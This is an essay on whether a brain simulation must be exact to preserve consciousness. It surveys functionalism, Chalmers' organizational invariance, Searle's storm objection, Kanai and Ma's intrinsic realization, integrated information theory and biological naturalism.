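# Must a simulation of a brain be exact to preserve consciousness?

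## Functionalism and the problem of the imperfect copy

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A state is pain, or the belief that it is raining, because of how it relates to the system's inputs, outputs and other states. The material matters only because some materials can support those relations and others can't. On this view, a computer with exactly the same organisation as a human brain would have the same experiences. But no simulation will match a brain in every detail, so functionalists who expect simulated brains to be conscious need to explain how close a simulation has to come.

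A simulation is a process whose states represent the states of another process as it unfolds, just as a climate model's numbers represent a storm's pressure and temperature. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) distinguishes simulating a brain from implementing a computation and from duplicating the brain's physical makeup.

Consciousness, in this debate, means experience, not wakefulness or intelligence. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it through examples such as feeling the sting of a pinch or humming a tune silently. There is something it is like to have these experiences, but nothing it is like to undergo some other mental processes, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina. Nobody has a "consciousness meter", as Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading*,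 so nobody can settle by measurement whether a slightly inaccurate simulation still has experiences.

### What functionalists hold

The standard example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. If the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres plays this role in humans, then a human whose C-fibres fire is in pain. A Martian without C-fibres can also be in pain if its silicon parts include a state with the same causes and effects.

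The most common argument for functionalism is multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can have different physical bases. Hilary Putnam, who gave functionalism its modern form in the 1960s, argued that if even one psychological description fits both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical basis in each, "the brain-state theory has collapsed" (quoted in the teaching notes *Putnam on identity theory*). Schwitzgebel adds the example of friendly aliens who protect an injured limb, seek medical help and swear revenge, but who may turn out to think by hydraulics.

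Functionalists disagree about which causal relations matter, and so about what a copy of a brain must preserve. Input-output functionalists, among whom Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, places David Lewis and David Armstrong, consider only, roughly, how the states of a brain's motor neurons depend on earlier states of its sensory neurons. On this view, if a robot's artificial network has the same dependence as a person's brain, the robot believes that voles are mammals if the person does, whatever processing happens between input and output. What Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism, the more common position, also takes into account the detailed neuron-level processing throughout the brain.

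In an early version of functionalism, Putnam's *The nature of mental states* proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Its model came from computer science: the probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend on its input. A much smaller machine in Block's *What is functionalism* illustrates the idea. It has two states, S1 and S2, and takes in a string of 1s. If it receives a 1 in S1, it outputs "Odd" and goes into S2. If it receives a 1 in S2, it outputs "Even" and goes back to S1. It therefore tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. S1 is defined entirely by its relations to S2, the input and the outputs, so either relays or cogs could realize it.

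Psychofunctionalists leave it to science to discover the causal roles that define mental states. For example, a psychologist may explain forgetting by positing a process of "memory trace decay" that stress affects in distinctive ways. Any neural process that plays this role is trace decay, whatever its chemistry. As science specifies the roles in more detail, fewer creatures have states that fill them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that, on this view, a creature sharing only the rough causal patterns of human psychology would not share human mental states, and many psychofunctionalists accept that result. An approximate simulation of a human brain could be such a creature.

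Computational functionalists make the stronger claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Schwitzgebel's essay *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* illustrates the difference, again with pain. A functionalist who doesn't make this claim can insist that a state isn't pain unless it tends to produce actual screaming, protest and avoidance. A computational functionalist will accept that a program is in pain if its states follow one another in the right pattern, even if its only outputs are numbers. So a functionalist can hold that even a perfectly accurate simulation has no experience, because it lacks a body.

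### From identical to nearly identical

Chalmers begins with a computer that has, for each neuron in a brain, an element that perfectly duplicates its input-output behaviour, and likewise for any smaller parts that matter. The computer is then a functional isomorph of the brain, which means it has the same organisation at that level of detail, or grain, and is in the corresponding state. Chalmers argues that functional isomorphs have the same conscious states. Consciousness would then be an organizational invariant, a property that survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction. Being a computer is such a property, since a simulated computer is a computer, but being wet is not.

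Even if the functionalist is right that two systems with the same organisation have the same experience, nothing follows about two systems whose organisation differs slightly. In symbols, if experience is a function of organisation, E = f(O), then each O has a single E, but this leaves open how f behaves close to a given O. Small errors might change nothing, change experience a little, or end it. Chalmers predicts that a "good enough" computer simulation of a conscious brain would itself have experiences, and of the same kinds as the brain's, but an argument about systems with exactly the same organisation doesn't establish what counts as good enough.

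A small change to Block's machine shows that the gap is real. If we change one entry in its table so that on a 1 in S2 it says "Even" and stays in S2, then given a row of 1s it says "Odd" once and "Even" from then on. It no longer tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even. On the strict definition it has also lost S1, even though its first state responds to a 1 exactly as before. S1 was defined as the first of two states related in a particular way, and the altered machine has no such pair. If a mind consisted of states defined like that, one wrong entry would eliminate them all. A brain is not a two-state machine, and perhaps most single errors in a simulated brain would make no significant difference, but that is a claim about brains and needs its own evidence.

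Functionalists face a version of this problem even without computers, because people differ. Psychological theories define each mental state partly by its relations to many others, and two people who reason differently, or whose desires affect their beliefs differently, may have no state with exactly the same relations. Taken strictly, the definitions may imply that these two people never have the same type of mental state, even pain. Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a creature has states of the same type as ours if its states *approximately* realize the theory, or realize some defining part of it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is hard to specify what counts as an approximate realization, or which part of the theory defines the states.

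Pelczar defines mainstream functionalism to cover similar systems as well as identical ones. On this definition, systems with identical functional organisation have identical mental properties, if any, and systems with similar organisation have correspondingly similar ones. The second claim does not follow from the first, and the word "correspondingly" presupposes a way to measure similarity in organisation, a way to measure similarity in experience, and a rule for matching the two.

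A functionalist can hardly reject the additional assumption and insist on exact sameness if Schwitzgebel is right that no two materials respond in exactly the same way to every disturbance. Silicon would then never behave exactly like nerve tissue, so anyone who accepts a different material must also accept some difference in function. Schwitzgebel observes that functionalists "tend not to commit to specifics" about how much, and offers a rough standard. A robot that divides its visual world into objects, stores long-term memories, combines words by a grammar, monitors its own bodily condition and goals, and performs the rest of the most important cognitive functions is "probably close enough" to have mentality like ours. A single giant lookup table probably isn't. This standard may be enough for deciding whether a robot has a humanlike mind, but a robot could meet it and still have experiences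 quite unlike those of any particular person.

### Some experience, the same experience, the same person

"Preserving consciousness" may mean that a simulation has some experience, that it has the same experience as the original, or that it is the same person. Chalmers treats these separately, and the question about the person can be set aside. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same organisation and, on his view, the same conscious states, yet killing the twin would not kill Chalmers. Even a perfect match therefore does not settle whether a simulation is the same person, though accuracy may still matter to survival, for instance on theories that require continuity of memory.

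Fidelity, the closeness of the match in some stated respect, bears directly only on the questions about experience. If the original is conscious, a simulation with the same experience is conscious too. But a simulation could be conscious without having the same experience as the original, as every other conscious creature is. A simulation that could no longer tell red from green might be like a colour-blind person, who still sees, but differently. A reader commenting on Euan McLean's essay *Is the mind a program?* thought a simulation would be close enough to be conscious if it differed from the original no more than the original would differ from their usual self after very little sleep.

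On a functionalist view, many different organisations support experience of some kind, but far fewer, possibly just one at the relevant grain, support the exact experience of a given brain at a given moment. An error in a simulation can therefore change the experience without ending it. The octopus nervous system is organised very differently from ours, with most of its neurons in the arms and a brain shaped like a doughnut. If octopuses feel pain, then pain of some sort tolerates large differences in organisation. McLean's later essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* grants that octopus pain and human pain may be of one type, but asks why anyone should think that they feel the same. Answering that they feel the same because they play the same role would assume functionalism in an argument for it. That seems right, so the octopus can be evidence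 that experience tolerates differences in organisation, but it is not much evidence that the quality of the experience does.

McLean observes that the more of the mind a simulation leaves out, the more its experience would differ from the original's, and the more likely it is that something missing was necessary for having experience at all.

### How fine the simulation has to be

*Two flavors of computational functionalism*, the first essay in McLean's 2024 series on the forum LessWrong, sets out two claims at opposite ends of the debate. The "theoretical" claim is that a computer simulation of a human brain, with the physics simulated perfectly down to the atoms, would cause that brain's conscious experience. The "practical" claim is that the same is true of a much coarser simulation that captures the brain's dynamics at some higher level of description and keeps pace with real time on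 a classical computer small and light enough to fit on the surface of the Earth. McLean treats the two claims as points on a spectrum, with intermediate claims possible.

Simulating a brain's atoms would take vastly more computation than simulating it at the level of synapses. McLean estimates that an exact quantum simulation of the atoms would need more operations for a single step of simulated time than there are atoms in the observable universe. Approximate methods, whose operation count grows with the cube of the number of particles, would still need about 10⁷⁵ operations a step. By contrast, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Quantum computers might make the atomic simulation feasible in principle, though McLean thinks that relying on them abandons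 the practical claim.

Someone who thinks the brain's chemical dynamics are indispensable can accept the theoretical claim and reject the practical one, because a simulation of every atom would include those dynamics as well as those of the neurons. McLean regards the practical claim as closer to the spirit of functionalism, since functionalists originally hoped to explain the mind at a level below behaviour and above biology. *Is the mind a program?* restates the theoretical claim in terms of "arbitrarily high-fidelity" simulation, which is easier to work with than perfect simulation. Perfect accuracy may be unattainable, but an arbitrarily faithful simulation only has to keep its errors below whatever size matters to experience, if there is such a size.

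McLean rejects the practical claim, arguing that the brain probably has no simple level of description that both determines experience and predicts its own future without finer detail. That argument targets the claim that a simulation would have the *same* experience. McLean says the weaker claims, that a simulation would have similar experience or at least some, are much less exposed to it, but adds that a functionalist who falls back on them must concede that the program can't fully specify the experience if the simulation's experience differs from the brain's. This last step doesn't follow. Two systems that ran exactly the same program but differed in experience would refute computational functionalism, but an approximate simulation runs a slightly different program, so a functionalist can expect its experience to differ.

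Bostrom assumes less than either of McLean's claims. His argument that we may be living in a simulation requires the premise that simulated people can be conscious. He calls the general idea substrate-independence and assumes only a weak form of it, that subjective experience would arise if the computational processes of a human brain were "structurally replicated in suitably fine-grained detail", for example at the level of individual synapses. He does not require the simulation to reproduce the experience of any particular brain. He grants that neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors affect thought and learning, but holds that they affect experience only through their influence on computation. He reasons that if experience can't differ without a difference in synaptic discharges, a simulation needs no detail below the synapse.

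That reasoning picks out a level of detail to simulate, but not how accurate the simulation must be at that level. Under Bostrom's premise, two brains with the same discharges would have the same experience, but the premise does not cover brains whose discharges sometimes differ. The chemicals also help determine when synapses discharge, so a simulation that ignores them will get some discharges wrong. A programmer could build their average effect into the model of each synapse, but would still need to know how large the remaining errors were and whether errors of that size affect experience.

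## Why a simulation might lack what the original has

Some critics of functionalism think a simulated brain would have no experience, however closely it followed the original, just as a weather model produces no rain, however accurate its forecasts are.

### The storm objection

The philosopher John Searle compared models of consciousness with models of the weather. In a version quoted by Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness*, Searle points out that nobody expects a computational model of rainstorms in London to make us wet. People who expect a computational model of consciousness to be conscious are, he says, making "the same mistake". The argument runs as follows:

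1. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't wet anything.
2. A computer simulation of consciousness is related to consciousness as the simulated storm is related to the storm.
3. Therefore a computer simulation of consciousness isn't conscious.

Functionalists agree that simulated rain is dry, so the argument depends on whether consciousness is like rain in this respect. Simulations sometimes do have the properties of the things they simulate, so a general rule that they never do can't support the comparison. Reichert borrows a counterexample from a colleague, Shamil Chandaria, in which a computer simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator has no plastic case, but it really does add. A simulation doesn't automatically have the properties of its target, but that doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like the plastic case or the addition.

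Reichert also considers a reading that makes the conclusion trivial, in which "a simulation of consciousness" means fake consciousness. No functionalist claims that fake consciousness is real. Functionalists propose to simulate a brain, and think the result might be conscious because it might perform the same computation. Replying that it can't be conscious because it's only a simulation assumes the point in dispute, as would assuming that the simulation is conscious.

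Searle also made an argument about understanding rather than experience. He imagined a man who follows English instructions to operate the valves in a huge system of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and turning the right valves produces the correct answer in Chinese. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the brain's activity and lack its causal powers. The pipes already reproduce every firing, and Searle's objection would be the same if they simulated the chemistry too, so it doesn't depend on the simulation being inaccurate.

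### Flying, digestion and experience

Chalmers (2012) argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that whether a simulation shares a property of its target depends on whether that property is an organizational invariant. An organizational invariant is a property that survives any change that preserves the system's pattern of causal relations, which he calls its causal topology. Causal topology leaves out what the parts are made of and how the connections between them work, so it stays the same if we move the system, stretch it, swap a small part for another that does the same local job, or replace a mechanical link with an electrical one.

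If we bring an aeroplane down to the ground while its parts go on interacting as before, it is no longer flying, because flying depends on height. Digestion requires breaking down food and extracting energy. If we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point the system would stop doing this and would no longer be digesting. A hurricane needs wind and air. A computer simulation can preserve the causal pattern of any of these, but that pattern alone isn't enough for flight, digestion or a hurricane.

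One might object that digestion is a computation too, since every physical process implements some computation. Chalmers accepts this, but notes that his desktop computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. So implementing that computation isn't what makes a stomach digest. Functionalists like Chalmers claim that minds are different, and that a system has a mind because it implements the right computation.

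Chalmers argues that systems with the same causal topology share two sorts of mental property, and he treats each sort separately. He argues that belief, learning and perception are matters of causal role, so two systems with the same causal topology will share them, except where the environment contributes. For example, a system that knows it is raining will stop knowing it if we move it somewhere dry, though nothing inside it has changed. Experience is harder because Chalmers doubts that a causal role can define what a pain or a colour is like, so he uses a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace neurons one at a time. He argues that if experience changed while the causal pattern stayed the same, the person could never notice.

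Chalmers also remarks that no physical ingredient is obviously essential to a mind the way air is essential to a hurricane. This is much weaker support, because an ingredient can be essential without being obvious. People had the concept of water long before anyone knew it contained hydrogen. The claim that experience is an organizational invariant therefore rests mostly on the replacement argument.

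If the claim is true, the storm objection fails, because a simulation with the same causal topology as a conscious brain would have the brain's experience as well as represent it. Chalmers applies this even to a simulation that a person runs by moving slips of paper, one for each neuron. The person needn't understand anything or feel anything new, since the experience would belong to the whole system.

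All of this assumes that the machine running the simulation has the brain's causal topology. Chalmers says that it will "if appropriately designed". He distinguishes a program, an abstract object, from its implementation, in which circuits and voltages act on one another somewhat as neurons do. Whether they do so in the same pattern depends on the hardware, so we need to look carefully at what a computer does when it simulates a brain.

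### Simulation, implementation, realization and duplication

Whether one thing simulates another depends partly on how we interpret it. Reichert gives the example of a computer solving the equation for a harmonic oscillator. The same numbers can represent the stretch of a spring or the angle of a pendulum, and nothing in the computer determines which one it is simulating. Kanai and Ma define external simulation as relative to an observer, who decides what the states represent. Experience presumably doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation, so being interpretable as a brain wouldn't be what makes a simulation conscious.

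Implementation is a stronger relation. A physical system implements a computation if its states correspond to the computation's states and follow one another as the computation's rules require, for every input the rules cover. Chalmers defines this precisely for a simple machine whose rules have the form (S, I) → (S′, O′): in state S with input I, go to state S′ and produce output O′. There must be a mapping *f* from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to the machine's such that, for every rule, whenever the system is in a state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this reliably causes it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′.

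Putnam argued that almost any object implements almost any simple machine, because we can label the object's successive states between 12:00 and 12:10 with whatever states the machine would go through. The word "reliably" rules this out, because such labels match only what happened in those ten minutes. For example, Block's two-state machine tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. A recording that plays "Odd, Even, Odd" matches the machine if three 1s arrive at the right times. But it would play "Even" whether or not a second 1 arrived, so it doesn't implement the machine. When a computation has many parts, a system can't meet the reliability requirement by luck. Chalmers calculates that a machine with a thousand parts, each with ten possible states, imposes at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ constraints on how the physical system must behave.

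Kanai and Ma think that consciousness needs something stronger still, which they call intrinsic realization. An observer with an ingenious code might group a system's physical states so that the groups follow a computation's rules on all the relevant inputs, even though the groups play no role in how the system works. For a system to realize the computation intrinsically, the groups must mark real distinctions in the system that affect what it does next and how it responds when disturbed.

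Their toy machine shows what this involves. It has two binary parts, x and y, and a binary input. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y becomes 1 if x's old value and the input differ, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both parts start at 0 and the input stays at 0, the output is 0 forever. If we set y to 1 once, the output begins to alternate between 0 and 1. A chip with one register for x and another for y will do the same when we set the matching register, so it realizes the machine. A device that plays back a string of 0s produces the same output when undisturbed, but it has no y to set.

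Duplication also reproduces the original's physical makeup, at the level of description being considered. Kanai and Ma hold that if consciousness is computational, simulating a brain is not enough to guarantee consciousness, though duplicating the brain is more than is needed.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* gives a different account of duplication, starting from Searle's phrase "causal powers". Copying *all* the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain would mean copying the speaker's memories and emotions too, which surely isn't necessary for understanding Chinese. On this account, a duplicate needs only the causal powers relevant to some phenomenon, and a scientific model of that phenomenon specifies which ones they are. A model consists of a mathematical structure, an interpretation of its variables as measurable properties, and an interpretation of its rules as causal processes.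 A system simulates the target if its states map onto the mathematical structure. It duplicates the target if it also has those properties and undergoes those processes, so the model is true of both.

The paper's main example is a simple model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid holds a 0 for empty ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree. At each step, a burning tree becomes empty ground, and a tree next to a burning tree catches fire. There are several ways to build something that follows these rules:

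- A laptop represents each square with a pair of capacitors, which it charges and discharges in step with the model. It simulates the fire, but nothing in it burns.
- A group of students puts candles on a large chessboard, lights one in the middle, and then lights and removes others as the rules dictate. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads because the students spread it, so this is still a simulation.
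- The students replace the candles with matches, placed so that each burning match sets light to its neighbours. Now heat spreads the fire, as it does in a forest, and the matches duplicate the fire.

This example shows that accuracy and duplication are different. The laptop can follow the rules for a million steps without a mistake and still burn nothing. If one of the matches is damp and fails to light, the matches follow the rules less accurately than the laptop does, but the others still burn. The paper grants that no two natural systems match exactly, so it requires only that the duplicate's measurements stay within the margin of error we would accept for the model itself.

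The paper uses a 2008 model of the mammalian thalamocortical system by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman to show what duplicating a brain would take. The model has a million neurons and half a billion synapses, described by more than two billion equations, and it ran on 60 processors. A duplicate would need a vast number of parts that have the electrical properties of neurons and work by ion transport, with connections that dopamine modifies, but the processors had no such parts or connections.

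The paper's standard for duplicating a *computation* is looser about materials but still excludes digital computers. It requires physical quantities that rise and fall in proportion to the variables of the computation. In a digital simulation of a neural network, a unit's activity is typically a number stored as a pattern of 32 charged and discharged capacitors. If the activity rises by half, no voltage has to rise by half. A mechanical network of wooden levers and strings meets the standard, because its levers move in proportion to the activity they stand for.

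The paper doesn't argue that experience depends on this kind of proportion, and it is hard to see why it would. Kanai and Ma's definition requires only that the states make a causal difference. A pattern of charges in memory does that, because changing it changes what the computer does next. A critic who thinks only a duplicate could be conscious still has to say which of the properties a simulation lacks are relevant to experience.

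### When accuracy matters

Suppose that experience depends only on computation. Then a machine that implements the same computation as a conscious brain (or realizes it, by Kanai and Ma's stricter standard) has the same experience. The machine may lack blood, warmth and a biological origin, and it may be a simulation, but by assumption none of this affects experience.

Suppose that experience depends partly or wholly on something other than computation, such as metabolism or the shape of an electric field. A more accurate program would match the brain's organisation more closely, but it wouldn't give the hardware this missing property. If a simulation lacks experience for this reason, it will lack experience however accurate it becomes.

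The question of how exact a simulation must be arises only if experience depends on computation. If it does, an error changes what determines experience, and we can ask how large an error must be to matter. Kanai and Ma's theorem about approximate simulations makes the same assumption, and also assumes that small changes in organisation make only small changes in experience. If experience depends on something other than computation, simulating molecules instead of neurons would not supply it, just as a more precise weather model would not produce rain.

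People who say that "the chemistry matters" could mean two things. They may think, like Bostrom, that chemicals matter only through their effect on the brain's computation, in which case a simulation that leaves them out is simply inaccurate. Or they may think the chemicals themselves are necessary. A good way to tell is to ask whether they would accept a perfect simulation of the chemistry as enough for consciousness.

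The other qualification is that experience may depend on both the right kind of hardware and how it is organised. In that case, accuracy matters again once the hardware is right. Suppose only living cells can support experience, and someone grows a network of them to imitate a particular brain. Whether the network has the same experience as that brain, or any at all, could well depend on how closely its organisation matches the brain's.

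Kanai and Ma reply that critics can't rule out consciousness in a system just by calling it a simulation. Critics have to name a structure that the simulation fails to realize and explain why consciousness requires it. Kanai and Ma support this with a theorem that if consciousness depends on intrinsic causal organisation, any system that realizes a brain's organisation shares the brain's conscious properties. They admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from their definitions. It also assumes that consciousness depends on organisation, which many critics deny, so functionalists have to argue for that assumption. The demand on critics is still reasonable, and some meet it much better than others.

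### Integrated information theory

The most precise answer comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified and having definite contents, and specifies what a physical system must be like to have them. It states these requirements in terms of cause-effect power, the capacity of a system to affect itself. Roughly, theorists measure how unified this power is by finding the division of the system that disrupts it least and calculating how much is lost. They call the result φs. If some division loses nothing, φs is zero, and the theory implies that the system as a whole has no experience.

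A set of parts that maximizes φs is called a complex. According to the theory, a complex is conscious, and its experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects among its parts. Another quantity, Φ, sums up that structure and measures how conscious the complex is.

According to Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a neuron that is silent but could fire also contributes to experience, because it still has cause-effect power. On this view, experience depends on what the parts can do to one another as well as what they are doing.

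Tononi and Christof Koch applied the theory to a computer whose software simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses, and concluded that the computer would not share our consciousness. They compared the simulation to that of a star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer because only real mass does that. Similarly, they argued, only real cause-effect power makes a system conscious. The computer does have real causal powers, but they belong to its circuits. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that Tononi and Koch expected a computer to have very low Φ because each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

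Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through an example in which a 117-unit computer simulates a target system of four binary units. The computer has registers that hold the simulated state, a stored program that encodes the target's rules, a clock, and a component that uses the state and the program to compute the next state. It needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely without error.

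The four units of the target form a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer's causal structure stayed much the same when it simulated a different target, even though the new target's structure was very different from the old one's. On this theory, then, the computer lacks the target's experience even though it simulates the target perfectly.

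*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that two systems can have the same transitions between whole-system states and still differ in integrated information. A simulation therefore can't remove this difference by matching the brain's sequence of states more closely.

These calculations cover only very small systems. Marshall and colleagues extend the conclusion to larger computers by arguing that a computer with the same architecture could simulate any target while remaining just as fragmented. That is plausible for the design they studied, but nobody has calculated Φ for a computer simulating a brain, and doing so becomes infeasible as systems grow. Findlay and colleagues cautiously conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

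A functionalist will ask why we should look at all 117 units, since four of the computer's registers go through the same states as the target's four units. Treated as a system of four large parts, the computer would seem to have the target's organisation. Marshall and colleagues answer that a theorist can't group small units into a large one at will. A large unit must itself have unified cause-effect power, because a unified whole can't consist of parts that lack it. The computer's units that meet this requirement don't correspond to the four registers, and so much of the causal interaction passes through bottlenecks that no large complex can form at a coarser grain either.

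Under the theory's exclusion postulate, a system is also conscious at only one grain, the one at which φs is greatest. Kanai and Ma object that treating pieces of hardware as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside the system, and that the system's own units might be combinations of hardware variables. They also leave open the possibility that a system could be conscious at several grains at once. A simulation could then have experience at the grain of its simulated neurons, whether or not it had any at the grain of its transistors.

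Kanai and Ma say that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether exclusion is true. But giving up exclusion wouldn't be enough, because Marshall and colleagues find that the computer also fails to reproduce the target's causal structure at coarser grains. A functionalist would also have to reject the theory's rules about what counts as a unit. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the grain. Allowing several grains also means that one machine could contain several subjects of experience. Chalmers already accepts something similar, since he thinks that a person who memorised a simulation of someone else's brain and ran it mentally would house a second mind.

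The best evidence for integrated information theory comes from studies of people. Marshall and colleagues cite the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. These results support the idea that consciousness needs activity that is both unified and varied, but they are much weaker evidence that a perfect simulation would be unconscious. Anaesthesia changes the brain's computation as well as its causal structure, so a functionalist would also expect experience to fade.

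Integrated information theory doesn't require biological material. Marshall and colleagues leave open that neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the layout of a nervous system, could support a large complex. They propose to program a model of such a computer to imitate a simple target and then compare the two causal structures, which will require a measure of distance that ignores how the units are labelled. The question of how close the match must be therefore still arises, but it concerns the machine's wiring instead of the accuracy of its program. This also narrows the disagreement with Chalmers. If each neuron were replaced with a chip that had the same causal relations to its neighbours, integrated information theorists could agree that experience would survive. But they deny that an ordinary computer running a brain simulation has the brain's causal topology.

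### Life

Biological naturalists think the missing property is biological. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, and Reichert quotes him as holding that "consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms". In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) says that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes biological naturalism as the stronger view that a living substrate is necessary.

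A program could calculate the exact concentration of every molecule in every cell of a brain without making the computer alive. The simulated cells would take in simulated glucose, but the computer would still run on electricity. In this respect metabolism is like digestion, which Chalmers agrees a simulation doesn't reproduce. The disagreement is over whether experience depends on metabolism. Seth also mentions simulated rainstorms, but Reichert reads him as claiming only that a simulation doesn't automatically share the properties of what it simulates.

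Kanai and Ma reply that pointing to biological material doesn't explain why experience needs it. An artificial heart contains no living muscle, yet it pumps blood, because muscle matters to pumping only through what it does. Biological naturalists have to show that metabolism isn't related to experience in the way muscle is related to pumping. The fact that everything we confidently regard as conscious is alive supports them only a little, because all of these creatures also have nervous systems with complex organisation.

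Much also depends on which feature of life is supposed to matter for experience, a question Reichert presses. Living things monitor their own condition and act to keep it within limits. If experience depends on this pattern of self-regulation, it may depend on organisation after all, and a simulation that included the body could reproduce the pattern more or less accurately. If experience depends on cells physically rebuilding themselves from matter and energy, no program will produce it, though an artificial organism might. Kanai and Ma can accept either possibility and ask only that critics say which one they mean.

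### Fields and uncomputable physics

The same ambiguity affects the idea that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field. A simulation can represent that field as numbers. The computer running it has an electromagnetic field too, but the computer's circuits determine that field's shape, and more accurate numbers won't make it resemble the brain's. If experience requires a physical field of a certain shape, the simulation lacks that field however accurate it is. But the field might matter only because it influences when neurons fire, in which case the concern is whether the simulation reproduces that influence accurately enough. Kanai and Ma argue more generally that if the precise values of continuous quantities matter to consciousness, any measure of how close a simulation comes must take them into account.

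A simulation would face a different problem if the brain relied on uncomputable physics. A process is uncomputable if no program could work out its results in every case, however much time and memory it had. The physicist Roger Penrose speculated that quantum gravity is uncomputable and plays a part in human thought. If he is right, computers couldn't even do what brains do. Searle, by contrast, denied that a simulation would have a mind even if it did everything right.

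Chalmers finds no evidence for Penrose's suggestion in current physics. If the basic laws of physics are computable, he argues, then a computer can simulate the processes in each neuron, and therefore the whole brain. Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas also argued from Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system of a certain kind leaves some arithmetical statements unprovable. They claimed that people can see that these statements are true, so human thought must go beyond any program. Chalmers replies that seeing this for any given system requires knowing whether the system is consistent, and there is no reason to think that we can always know that.

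If Penrose were right, the problem with a digital simulation would be its inexactness. It would sooner or later depart from what the brain does, and better programming couldn't remove every error. But this wouldn't show that experience depends on anything besides organisation. A machine that exploited the same physics might have both the brain's behaviour and its experience, and Kanai and Ma leave room for analog devices of this sort. A digital simulation might also keep up with the brain for a long time, because for any finite stretch of behaviour there is a program that reproduces it, but no program could get every possible case right.

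## What "exact" can mean

A simulation can match a brain exactly in one respect and not at all in another. Before asking whether a simulation has to be exact, we need to know what it is supposed to match, and in how much detail. There are four main options, from weakest to strongest:

1. The simulation produces the same outputs as the original on one particular run.
2. It produces the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs.
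3. It also has the same internal transitions at a stated grain. Every part that a description at that grain mentions has a counterpart, and the counterparts affect one another by the same rules.
4. It has the same microphysics, down to the last particle.

Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine shows how these come apart. With u for the input bit, the rules for its bits x and y are

x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u,

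where x′ and y′ are the new values, and XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is x. A recording can match the machine's outputs on one run. A table that lists the right output for every history of inputs matches them on all runs, though it may contain nothing that corresponds to y. A chip with a register for each bit also matches the transitions. If the original is itself a chip, only an atom-for-atom copy would match its microphysics.

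If both systems start in corresponding states, each kind of match guarantees the weaker kinds but not the stronger ones. Input-output functionalists require only that the simulation produce the same output as the brain for every input, while mainstream functionalists also require the internal transitions to match. A recording meets neither requirement. Kanai and Ma reject the demand for identical microphysics because no two physical systems agree in every microscopic detail.

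"The same internal transitions" can mean several different standards, because we can describe a brain in terms of regions, neurons, synapses or molecules. A simulation might match a brain exactly at the level of regions but poorly at the level of neurons. Kanai and Ma accept that we can't ask whether two systems have the same organisation until we have chosen a level of detail. Similarly, Chalmers points out that the computer on his desk was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time, along with many simpler computations, so there was no single computation that it was performing.

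Some descriptions don't include rules for a simulation to match. In the two-bit machine, the next value of y depends on x, so we can't predict y's next value if we describe only y and the input.

### A rule for every part

The earlier definition of implementation, with rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), treats a machine's whole state as a single label. Chalmers thinks this is too crude for minds and replaces it with the combinatorial-state automaton, a machine whose state is a list of values, one for each part:

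[S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]

The inputs and outputs are lists too. Each part has its own rule, which determines its next value from the current values of all the parts and inputs:

Sⱼ′ = Fⱼ(S₁, …, Sₙ, I₁, …, Iₖ)

Each output has a rule of the same form. A model of a brain might have one part for each neuron, with a rule for whether that neuron fires next, given which neurons are firing now.

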